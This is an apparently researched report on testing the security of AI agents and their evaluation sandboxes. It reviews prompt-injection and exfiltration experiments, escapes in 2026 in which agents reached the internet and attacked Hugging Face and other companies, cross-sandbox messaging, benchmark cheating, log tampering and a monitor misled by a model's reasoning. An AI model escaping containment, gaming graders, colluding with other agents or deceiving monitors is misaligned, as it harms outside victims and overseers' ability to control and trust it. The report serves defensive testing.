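| Prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |

The agent tried to send the data every time, and the allowlist blocked it. The researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's domain that was not on the list, so the result mainly confirms that the list was active. It doesn't show what happens when data leaves through a permitted destination, as in the example's chain.

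The other rates are probably higher than those for a current, well-defended product, because the model was small and the secret was already in its input. The experiment also covered only web requests, whereas *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a leak from Claude Code through a domain-name lookup, made by a network command that needed no approval. For the example assistant, a tester should collect records from the name servers, the package proxy and the email service, and search all of them for the planted string.

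### Old web flaws behind a model

Web developers have known for decades that a server must not trust what a browser sends it. They may be less careful with text from their own model, even though an outsider can influence that text. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes eight familiar flaws that can reappear when a server trusts the model's text.

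| Flaw | What happens when a model is involved | Do network rules help? |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery | A tool contacts an internal address that the outsider can't reach | Yes, by blocking the address |
| XML external entity | A program follows a reference in a file the model wrote | Yes, unless the reference is to a local file |
| Command injection | A tool runs the model's text as a system command | Partly, by limiting what the command can reach |
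| Template injection | The server runs the model's text as part of a page template | Partly, for the same reason |
| SQL injection | The model's query reads or changes too much of a database | Little |
| Insecure direct object reference | The system looks up another customer's record without checking who is asking | Little |
| Cross-site scripting | The user's browser runs code from the model's reply | Little |
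| Cross-site request forgery | A hostile page makes the user's browser write to the assistant's memory | Little |

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian don't discuss network rules for template injection or cross-site request forgery, so those two entries are inferences from how the flaws work. In general, network rules help when the attack needs a connection that the system doesn't normally use. They do little against a bad query sent over the permitted connection to a database, so the application has to check the query or the user's rights.

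Earlier research or public reports document five of the eight flaws in systems with language models. The researchers constructed the other three, the two kinds of request forgery and the XML flaw, by analogy. They tested only server-side request forgery, using an assistant they built to answer questions about concerts. Its only tool could fetch any web address. The tool ran on the same machine as an administrative program that accepted requests only from that machine and required no password, which made the tool a confused deputy.

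The researchers tried each of four direct attacks ten times on each of seven models, and 143 of the 280 attempts succeeded. All 40 attempts on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded, and none succeeded on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each set of ten attempts took place in one conversation, so earlier refusals could have affected whether the model refused later.

When the researchers added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt, all the direct attacks failed. But an instruction planted in a concert review still worked on Llama in all ten attempts, up from six without the list. The list may not have caused the rise, because the researchers also changed the planted text to include a claim that the list had been extended.

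A firewall between machines wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because a request from a machine to itself never passes through it. The tool has to refuse addresses that point to its own machine, or the machine has to block those requests with its own rules. The administrative program should also require a password.

### What system-wide tests find and cost

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for testing whole chains. The study covered 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. Its testing program starts with tools that could do serious damage, such as those that run commands, and works backwards to find other tools that could supply their input. It then writes requests that lead the agent through each chain and varies the hostile text until the attack succeeds or the attempts run out.

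The program confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. When the researchers switched off the part that traces chains, it found only 63. The number of separate repairs needed is probably lower than these counts suggest, because only 199 of the tools could do serious damage. Many of the flaws must therefore share a final tool with others, and fixing that tool may remove several flaws at once.

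The search took an average of 3.4 hours and about six million tokens per application, which many companies could afford. But it covered only a small share of the possible chains. An application with 50 tools has 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 possible sequences of three different tools, and the program selected about 119 chains per application. Most of the other sequences make no sense, but some may be dangerous. The method also concentrates on tools, so it wouldn't cover a chain that starts with a container escape.

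System-wide test results are also easy to misread. If an attack chain needs an outside connection, it will fail while the network blocks that connection, so the system passes the test even though the flaw in the tools is still there. The attack may start working when someone relaxes the network rule.

Evaluations are more informative when they record how far each attempt got. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) does this for attacks on an email assistant. Only 0.72% of attempts succeeded completely, but a further 46.80% got past the defence and stopped only because the model didn't call a tool. Many of those attempts might succeed if the assistant used a model that follows instructions more readily.

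### A workable combination

The owner of the example assistant can run the separate tests after every change, because they take little effort to run and each failure can be traced to one boundary. Fewer system-wide tests are needed, but they should cover each outcome that must never happen. In these tests, the tester plants a marked document, gives the assistant ordinary work, and records what crosses each boundary.

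When a chain succeeds, the tester can use the records to locate the missing check. For example, they can submit the recorded tool call to the gateway without involving the model. If the gateway accepts it, the company can add a rule there and test it separately from then on. Breaking any one step stops this chain, but a fix near the end is likely to stop others too.

Other tests fall between these two kinds and assume that an attacker already controls one component. The tester replaces that component with their own program, gives it the same connections and credentials, and checks what the rest of the system still prevents.

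| Component assumed to have fallen | What the tester's replacement does | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | Returns hostile tool calls | The gateway refuses calls beyond the employee's rights |
| Document index | Returns planted text for every search | No confidential text reaches a customer |
| Orchestrator | Sends the gateway calls in any employee's name | It can't act for an employee who isn't logged in |
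| Package proxy | Supplies altered libraries | The altered code can't leave the sandbox |
| Tool gateway | Asks for every password and changes any ticket | The secrets store and ticket service enforce their own limits |

The example would fail the orchestrator test. The gateway checks the employee's rights but relies on the orchestrator to identify the employee, so an intruder in the orchestrator could pose as anyone. To fix this, the company could have the login service issue a signed token that the gateway verifies itself. The intruder could still misuse the tokens of employees who are logged in, so the tokens should expire quickly.

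These tests don't require the tester to find a way into the component first, so their results remain useful when attackers discover new ways in. If the tester swaps the model for a hostile replacement, the results also stay valid when the company changes models.

Testing eight components one at a time takes eight tests, but testing every pair takes 28. The tester can begin with pairs in which one weakness could compromise both components, such as those that share a host, a password or a software library.

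## Keeping the test environment secure

Before testers can have a capable agent attack something, they have to build a system of several components. The agent needs a sandbox, machines to attack and usually a way to install software. The testers need a grading program, a copy of the correct answers, logs and a way to stop the run. The connections between these components cross trust boundaries, as in the example assistant, but testers have often chosen this agent's model for its skill at breaking into systems.

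A fault in the test environment can cause two problems, both of which occurred in 2026. An agent that gets out may attack real systems and harm people outside the test. The measurement can also be spoiled if an agent finds the answers, because it no longer has to solve the problem.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to their tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, describes similar harm from a different cause. Claude models attacked real companies during capture-the-flag exercises, in which they were supposed to break into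 a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI, on its own research systems | Anthropic, in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company |
| Isolation assumed | No direct internet access; software only through an internal package service | No internet access |
| False assumption | Agents couldn't use the package service to reach the internet | The environment was offline |
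| What the models reached | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems, including credentials and four private code repositories | Systems of three organisations, and outside systems again in a fourth incident |
| How the company found out | A security alert on 19 July, then a match between credentials that OpenAI found and ones that Hugging Face had replaced after its breach | A review of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |

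Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but the AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts missed some. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed more runs with internet access. One contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents occurred across seven runs. Those runs are a tiny share of the total, but that share isn't a rate of misbehaviour, because the wider search included a great deal of work unrelated to hacking.

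Neither company could rely on the victims to alert it. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Hugging Face did detect its breach and announced it on 16 July, but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, and didn't connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July.

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. The one partly independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, on behalf of METR and the research group Redwood Research, examining the agents' conduct. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, but the online version of their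 account gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when the first warning signs appeared.

### An open connection and a faulty service

Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the machines were online, so Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. A tester could probably have discovered this within a minute by trying to connect to an outside address from inside the environment.

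OpenAI's environment would have passed that test, because it blocked direct connections to the internet. On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the network still blocked its attempt to connect to the internet. The agent then got out through a weakness in the package service, which it was permitted to use.

To prepare for this kind of fault, testers can assume that the permitted service has already been compromised and check what its machine can reach. Fixing flaws one at a time isn't enough. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. The staff took the service offline, replaced it with a rebuilt version that blocked the known flaw, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the breach that followed depended on a separate flaw, which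 a test of the first repair would not have revealed.

The service also connected runs that were supposed to be separate. Each run had its own container, but many logged in to the service with the same credential, and agents used it to leave messages and files for one another. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential during the July repairs, but the agents soon found another way to leave messages. Evaluators would need to check here too, as described earlier for the package proxy, whether a second sandbox can read what the first one stored, and repeat the test after every repair.

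### How a faulty environment spoils the results

In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the records that its graders and monitors use. Even so, the attempts show that testers need to protect the grader and the logs from the agent as carefully as they protect the internet.

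Impossible tasks may have encouraged the cheating. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. ExploitGym's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible. An impossible task can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one, and it gives a persistent agent a reason to look for another way to succeed.

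Communication between agents also undermines the statistics, because the formulas for repeated attempts don't apply once agents can pass on answers. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. In the extreme case, a thousand successes might all come from one agent finding something and the others copying it.

An agent can also cheat without harming anyone outside the test environment. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent using Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects. In the default setting, the agent could use the internet, and its copy of each project still contained later versions that included the official fix. The paper compared this with a setting that removed the later versions and blocked outgoing traffic.

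| 60 attempts in each setting | Default | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 39 (65%) | 30 (50%) |
| Attempts with cheating | 19 | 0 |
| Found the fix in the project's history | 17 | 0 |
| Got the source over the network | 7 | 0 |

The 15-point gap in scores is uncertain because there were so few attempts. Treating the two sets of attempts as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 32 points. The cheating counts are much clearer. A firewall wouldn't have been enough, because 12 of the 19 cheating attempts didn't get the source over the network. Testers therefore need to look for answers inside the environment as well as close the routes out of it.

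Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, took a similar approach in June 2026 work that Liu and colleagues cite. Scores from open and isolated environments aren't directly comparable, so anyone publishing a score should say which kind of environment produced it. Liu and colleagues point out that isolation makes their own models look worse compared with models that others tested in the default setting.

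### Tests with the internet left on

Some evaluators connect a model to the internet on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI did this in a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 and reported on 4 August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. The model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

The testers had deliberately given the model a connection, so no isolation failed in this case. Their results are evidence about whether the model keeps to what it has permission to do when it could do more. A containment test measures what a model can reach if it tries. It doesn't show how the model would behave outside the sandbox, and good behavior with an open connection is no evidence that a sandbox would hold.

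A model's behavior also depends on the instructions and software around it. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model working on ExploitGym compromised infrastructure outside the exercise. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's products. This result supports using those protections in products, but it is weaker evidence about research tests, which run without them to measure a model's full abilities.

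Anthropic built a simulation of one of its own incidents and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real internet.

A model's statements about its surroundings are weak evidence. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed the real companies were part of the exercise. It later concluded that what the models had written didn't justify such a strong claim. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its actions barely changed unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

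### What stricter isolation costs

A stricter arrangement puts the container inside a virtual machine, as SandboxEscapeBench does, and cuts off all network access during the run. How much this reduces realism depends on what is being tested.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, to develop ways of finding hidden backdoors in AI models. Research teams submitted detection programs, which the programme tested on data the teams couldn't see, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. Blocking internet access during such tests would interfere little with the detectors' normal work, because a detector mainly needs the model it is examining.

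A real attacker can read documentation, download tools and look up recently published flaws. If an agent isolated from the internet can't, a low score may reflect the missing connection instead of a lack of skill, and testers might conclude that a dangerous model is safe. Isolation can also make a task impossible to grade. Liu and colleagues had to leave out several problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, partly because grading the official fix no longer worked under isolation.

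Testers can restore some realism by copying libraries, documentation and imitation websites into the environment before the run. They have to keep the answers out of these copies and check that the agent can still complete legitimate steps. Davidovich and colleagues use enablement probes in their sandboxes for the second check. The copies will eventually go out of date, which matters if a task depends on a recent flaw.

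After the breach, OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It now blocks high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through other services, and at most allows it to use a service that supplies cached pages. Under Anthropic's rule for outside testers, the only connection out of the environment should lead to the model itself, and the key for that connection should be stored elsewhere. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first try to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

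### Checks before and during a run

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) compares the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and derives a list of checks from them. The table shows the checks alongside what the companies reported.

| Check | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| State the objective and what is in scope | None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents said which systems the model could attack |
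| List the tools, credentials and routes to the outside | Many of OpenAI's runs shared one credential for the package service |
| Test those routes before the run | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environment was online |
| Keep network records and transcripts | Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it had kept the transcript |
| Decide who can pause the run, who handles an escalation and who notifies victims | OpenAI's staff traced an alert to ExploitGym in June and let the run continue |

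Siddik doesn't claim that any of these checks would have prevented the incidents. The review is a single-author preprint and relies on the companies' early accounts. The case for testing the routes is strongest for Anthropic's incidents, where the fault was an open connection. At OpenAI, the test would have needed someone as capable as the agents to attack the package service.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses before an evaluation and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This should happen without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers who plan thousands of runs should spend a long time on this stage.

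Anthropic recommends that prompts include an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of the claim "You do not have internet access". The claim turned out to be false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. An instruction still applies if the isolation fails, but it works only if the model obeys it.

Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is broken. Giving the agent a way to give up is also worthwhile. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

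### Deciding when to stop

OpenAI had warnings that could have led it to stop the evaluation earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service for messages and as a route to other systems. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the message board was.

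The person who can stop a run also needs the earlier warnings and a rule for acting on them. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every run of a particular evaluation at once, and a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

Anthropic's seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A monitor that compared their network traffic with a list of permitted targets could have stopped them long before they finished. Anthropic has since added a classifier, a program that labels activity as permitted or suspicious. It blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet connections before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person.

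Both companies also use AI monitors that read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour. The companies had already studied these incidents, so the tests may overstate how well the monitors would catch something new. They still show that a monitor needs evidence that the model's reasoning can't distort, such as the addresses the model contacted.

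The companies have also changed how they isolate their tests. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and is having pre-release models try to break them. A review of recent internal evaluations found that models had used several misconfigurations, though none led to a breach outside the sandbox.

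OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and enforces network limits both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. The cluster's limits help only if they don't depend on the sandbox's. Podala Narasimha proposes an experiment for layered defences in which one layer is switched off. Running it in a disconnected copy of the environment would test whether the cluster's limits work on their own.

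## What published frameworks cover and what they leave out

The owner of an AI system can take some tests from published frameworks instead of designing every one. Some frameworks only name a control, such as dividing the network into segments, and leave the owner to decide how to check it. Others also call for a test, and a few define what counts as a pass.

Three frameworks cover at least part of what the four tests examine. NIST is preparing overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could protect its most valuable models from the world's most capable attackers. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* is a method for scoring the sandboxes that agents run in.

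| Test | NIST's planned overlays | SL5 Standard | Agent Sandbox Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network segmentation | Control; a test for data leaks, as often as the owner chooses; no pass mark | Control; the same test; bans all outside connections, but sets no figure for its limit on outgoing data | Control; optional test; pass mark |
| Containers | Control; only general penetration testing; no pass mark | Control; no specific test or pass mark | Control; optional test; pass mark |
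| Trust boundaries | Control; threat modelling by developers; no pass mark | Control; a test with a clear pass, but only for AI chips | Control; partial optional test; pass mark |
| Hostile inputs | Control; only general penetration testing; no pass mark | Control; no agreed test; the owner sets the threshold | Out of scope |

The NIST column describes a plan, because NIST has not yet published a draft overlay. NIST originally aimed to release one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline and moved the target to between April and June. On 2 December, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only that outline and a concept paper from August 2025. (The project was called COSAiS until October, when NIST renamed it under an executive order that replaced "Artificial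 Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.)

The outline covers predictive AI, such as programs that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. The overlay for agents comes last of the four, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Organisations will be free to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. Many of the controls have blanks for the owner to fill in. One requires tests of whether data can leak out but lets the owner decide how often to run them, so testing every ten years would technically comply.

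The SL5 Standard is stricter but suits few systems. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard bans all connections to outside networks, so the example assistant could not comply because it has to send email. The document is a first draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that most well-known frameworks can't score a single sandbox. OWASP, a foundation that publishes advice on software security, has a list of the top ten risks for agents and a short guide to securing them. According to the article, both are useful as checklists but can't produce comparable scores. OWASP also has separate projects on AI testing and verification. The research organisation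 RAND defined five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and SL5 takes its name from the fifth. Those levels concern the theft of models from a developer, not whether a sandbox can contain an agent.

### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers.

| Layer | What the tester asks | In the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
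| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the program from the host? | The code sandbox's container |
| 2. Resource limits | How much processor time, memory and disk space can it use? | The container's control groups |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | What can it read, write and delete? | The folders visible in the sandbox |
| 4. Network boundary | What can it communicate with? | The rule that permits only the package proxy |
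| 5. Credentials and secrets | Which passwords and keys can it see? | The separate secrets store |
| 6. Action governance | What may it do with the access it has? | The tool gateway's checks |
| 7. Observability and audit | Can anyone see what it did? | The logs |

Each layer, including network limits, gets a strength score from 0 to 4 based on how hard the control is to get around.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
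|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces a limit | An open network |
| 1 | The program can ignore or avoid the limit | A proxy setting that programs are merely asked to use |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit, and the operator can change it | A proxy that all traffic has to pass through |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session | A network filter in the kernel |
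| 4 | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | No network device at all |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how precise the control is. An on/off switch gets 1, an allowlist gets 2, and a rule that examines each request's content gets 3.

The strength scores determine whether the sandbox "addresses" each of seven threats. To address data leaks, it needs scores of at least 2 for files, network and credentials. To address escapes, it needs at least 3 for compute isolation and 2 for resource limits.

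*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, gives the cloud service E2B a 4 for compute isolation because it uses small virtual machines. E2B scores 1 for credentials because programs in the sandbox can read them freely, so under the taxonomy's rules it only partly addresses data leaks. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and unprotected credentials, which gives owners a false sense of security.

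The scores reflect the type of control and are a poor guide to whether a particular installation has a flaw. The TechRadar article tries to score the environment that OpenAI's agents escaped before they broke into Hugging Face. Public accounts give too little detail to score most layers, but the network boundary looks like a 2. The agents got through it even though a 2 is high enough to count towards the pass marks for data leaks and lateral movement.

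Even a rating of 4 does not guarantee containment. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded so often that an ordinary virtual machine can't be relied on to contain such an agent. Even features that seem harmless, such as a display, give the agent more code to attack.

Most of the taxonomy's 26 product scores come from documentation, according to the TechRadar article. An owner can check a real sandbox with ast-probe, a small program that runs inside it and harmlessly tests each layer. But its network tests contact only well-known public addresses, so it wouldn't detect whether the example's code sandbox could reach the secrets store. It also can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox, and it can misclassify some virtual machines as having no isolation. The probe is a convenient check after each rebuild, but the owner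 still needs the 49 tests of forbidden connections.

When products are combined, the taxonomy takes the higher score at each layer, which assumes that both products control the same traffic and files. It also treats a layer as no stronger than the compute isolation it depends on, except for resource limits set on the host, on the grounds that an escape doesn't bypass them. This exception is doubtful, since an intruder who gains full control of the host can change those limits, and the taxonomy itself states elsewhere that an escape nullifies every other layer.

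Any layered checklist can obscure why a failure happened. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compared two sets of evaluation incidents across seven layers. Both sets involved all seven, but the causes within each layer were almost completely different.

### Stolen models and dishonest insiders

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The four tests barely cover theft of the weights. In the example, the network blocks the model server from opening connections, but an intruder could still hide pieces of the weights in the server's responses to the orchestrator.

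Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in an isolated part of the network, where hardware limits how much data can leave per second. They give no figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model. If the weights take up one terabyte, for example, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them at 10 megabytes per second, or 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second.

The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. It also doesn't stop someone from collecting the model's answers and using them to train an imitation, a risk that Thiergart and colleagues recognise. To check the limit, a tester puts a dummy file as large as the weights on a copy of the model server and tries to get it out through the permitted connections. The tester should report how long the transfer would take and whether anyone noticed the attempt.

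To guard against insiders, who already have access, the SL5 Standard requires two people for any operation on the most sensitive weights and has the developer recheck staff backgrounds every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private companies may be unable to vet people well enough for this level of attacker without government help.

Companies can test what one dishonest staff member could do, though few can test whether their staff are honest. In the test, a trusted administrator working alone tries to copy the dummy file or read every password in the secrets store. The attempt should fail without a second person's approval. The administrator then tries to approve the request from another account, to check that approval requires a second person and not just a second account.

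### Tampered parts and shared hardware

An owner may also install a component that someone has tampered with. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) shows that a tampered model can leak users' data through tools it has permission to use.

The taxonomy counts a tampered component as one of its seven threats, but it bases the score on the file, network and logging layers. These layers limit or reveal the damage, but none requires the owner to check the component itself. The SL5 Standard does require such checks. The developer must test any code before it runs next to the weights, and sign it cryptographically so that the system can detect later changes. Staff must also inspect hardware and keep a list of suppliers.

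The tester can check the signature control by changing one byte in copies of the model file, a software library and a tool description. The system should refuse to load any of them. Signature checks won't catch a malicious change the supplier made before signing, because the signature will be valid. The owner therefore also needs the earlier tests, which replace a component with a hostile one and check what the rest of the system prevents.

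Thiergart and colleagues apply the same approach to incoming data. All outside data stays in a separate area until a program has screened it for hostile content, and people review what the program flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker, and list how to test the screening programs as an open question.

Hardware can leak information through side channels such as timing, power use or radio emissions, even if every program on it is genuine. The SL5 Standard requires shielded cabinets around the most sensitive machines, with 100 decibels of attenuation, which reduces the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. The shielding stops someone outside from picking up the signals, but it doesn't stop leaks between two programs that share a processor inside the cabinet.

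Thiergart and colleagues list side channels among the attacks they consider but describe no test for leaks between programs on the same chip. They also note that makers of AI chips generally exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. None of the taxonomy's seven threats is specifically about side channels.

In the example, the risk arises if the code sandbox shares a processor with the secrets store. A tester can run a program in each. One program varies its workload in a secret pattern, and the other measures changes in its own speed to try to recover the pattern. If it recovers any of the pattern, information can cross between them. If it recovers nothing, another method might still work, so it is safer to run the secrets store on a separate physical machine and check regularly that nobody has moved it.

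### Policies with mistakes in them

Every framework in the table leaves the owner to write the rules. The taxonomy gives a policy program a strength of 2 and the highest score for precision, whether or not its rules are sensible. If a product can filter network traffic but leaves the filter off by default, its published score is for the product with the filter on. Reviewers have to note the difference, but anyone who looks only at the scores would miss it.

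Mistakes in policies may matter more as models improve. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down." A gap that a weaker model would never have found can therefore become a problem when a company switches to a more capable one.

The tests described earlier look for forbidden outcomes that the policy permits. Someone can check how well those tests work by planting errors in a copy of the policy. For the example's tool gateway, one error might let employees change tickets outside their department, and another might let the assistant attach any document to an email. If the tests detect only 15 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing real errors of the same kinds too. Someone other than the tests' designer should plant the errors, because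 one person may overlook the same possibilities in both tasks.

### Harm within the permissions granted

An agent can follow every rule in its policy and still do something nobody asked for. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. A sandbox controls only whether the agent can reach the resource. If the employee in the example asks the assistant to close one duplicate ticket and it closes 40 that look similar, the gateway may allow all 40 changes because the employee has permission to make them.

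CoSAI's remedy is to tie each permission to a particular person, action, resource and condition, and to let permissions shrink but never grow when one agent passes work to another. Under this rule, the assistant could close only the ticket the employee named. The rule works less well for vague requests, such as "tidy up the old tickets", because nobody has said which tickets count as old.

Anthropic has seen its Claude models do unrequested things to finish a task, including escaping a sandbox, searching a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and decrypting the answer key of a benchmark the model had recognised. Some of these actions crossed a boundary, but reading a project's history usually doesn't, because programmers need that access for ordinary work. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, wrong actions by the model were far more common than prompt injections.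 Neither source shows how often such actions occur in normal use.

An owner doesn't need an attacker to measure how often the assistant makes changes that a task didn't require. The assistant does several hundred ordinary tasks in a test copy of the system, which records every email, ticket change and file the assistant produces. Two people who know what the employees wanted then independently mark each unnecessary change. If they find none in 300 tasks, the true rate could still be 1% by the 3/*n* rule.

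Some of the tasks should be impossible with the assistant's permissions, because blocked agents often look for another way to finish. The assistant should instead stop and tell the employee why it can't complete the task.

### People who approve too readily

Many systems depend on a person to catch harmful actions, but the frameworks don't measure how well that person does it. The taxonomy doesn't score human approval, because the protection comes from the person rather than the sandbox. That makes the scores easier to compare, but an owner who relies on approval learns nothing from them about one of the most important controls.

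The percentage of requests that people approve is also a poor guide. Suppose the example's staff see 1,000 requests in a month, one of them harmful, and approve 93%. The harmful request may be among the 70 they refused or the 930 they approved. The owner needs to know how often staff approve harmful requests.

A tester can measure how often staff miss bad requests by mixing harmless imitations in with the genuine requests. An imitation might be a reply with the wrong customer's address or an attachment that doesn't belong. The system blocks these actions even if the employee approves them. The imitations should be rare, because staff who see one every few minutes will be more alert than usual. Staff must catch about 60 imitations without a miss to show that they miss fewer than 5%, and because the imitations are rare, the test may need to run for months.

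The SL5 Standard requires a second person for critical operations. If each person misses 20% of bad requests and they judge independently, both will miss 4%. If the second person just accepts the first person's decision, the rate stays at 20%. The tester can check for this by telling the second person, for some of the imitation requests, that a colleague has already approved them. If the second person misses more of those, the owner should hide the first decision until both have answered.

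### Noticing a failure and recovering from it

The TechRadar article finds two gaps in the taxonomy. The taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing stolen passwords. Its logging layer covers whether records are detailed and tamper-resistant but not how quickly a person learns of a problem, so a company could have a high score and still take days to respond.

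Speed mattered a great deal in the OpenAI incident, where more than a month passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the first repair. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writes that the security team acted only after the agents' traffic had crashed the package service, and that staff then rebuilt the service without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, draws partly on OpenAI's own account.

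A slow response can also undo other controls. At 100 kilobytes per second, a thief who goes unnoticed for 40 days can copy about 346 gigabytes, roughly a third of the one-terabyte model in the earlier illustration. In six hours, the thief could copy only 0.2% of the model, but that is still more than two gigabytes, enough to hold a great many customers' emails. The owner in the example therefore can't rely on a limit designed for weights to protect those emails.

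The SL5 Standard requires guards to respond to burglar alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how secrets are stored in the building. It sets no response time for alarms about data leaving the network, although later versions will cover more controls. NIST's outline proposes controls for monitoring and for failing safely, but no response times.

A tester can measure the whole response with a drill. Without warning the staff on duty, the tester makes the code sandbox attempt a forbidden but harmless connection and records when:

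- the system raises an alarm;
- a person reads it and understands what it means;
- someone stops the sandbox;
- the old passwords and keys no longer work;
- the assistant is running again from a clean copy.

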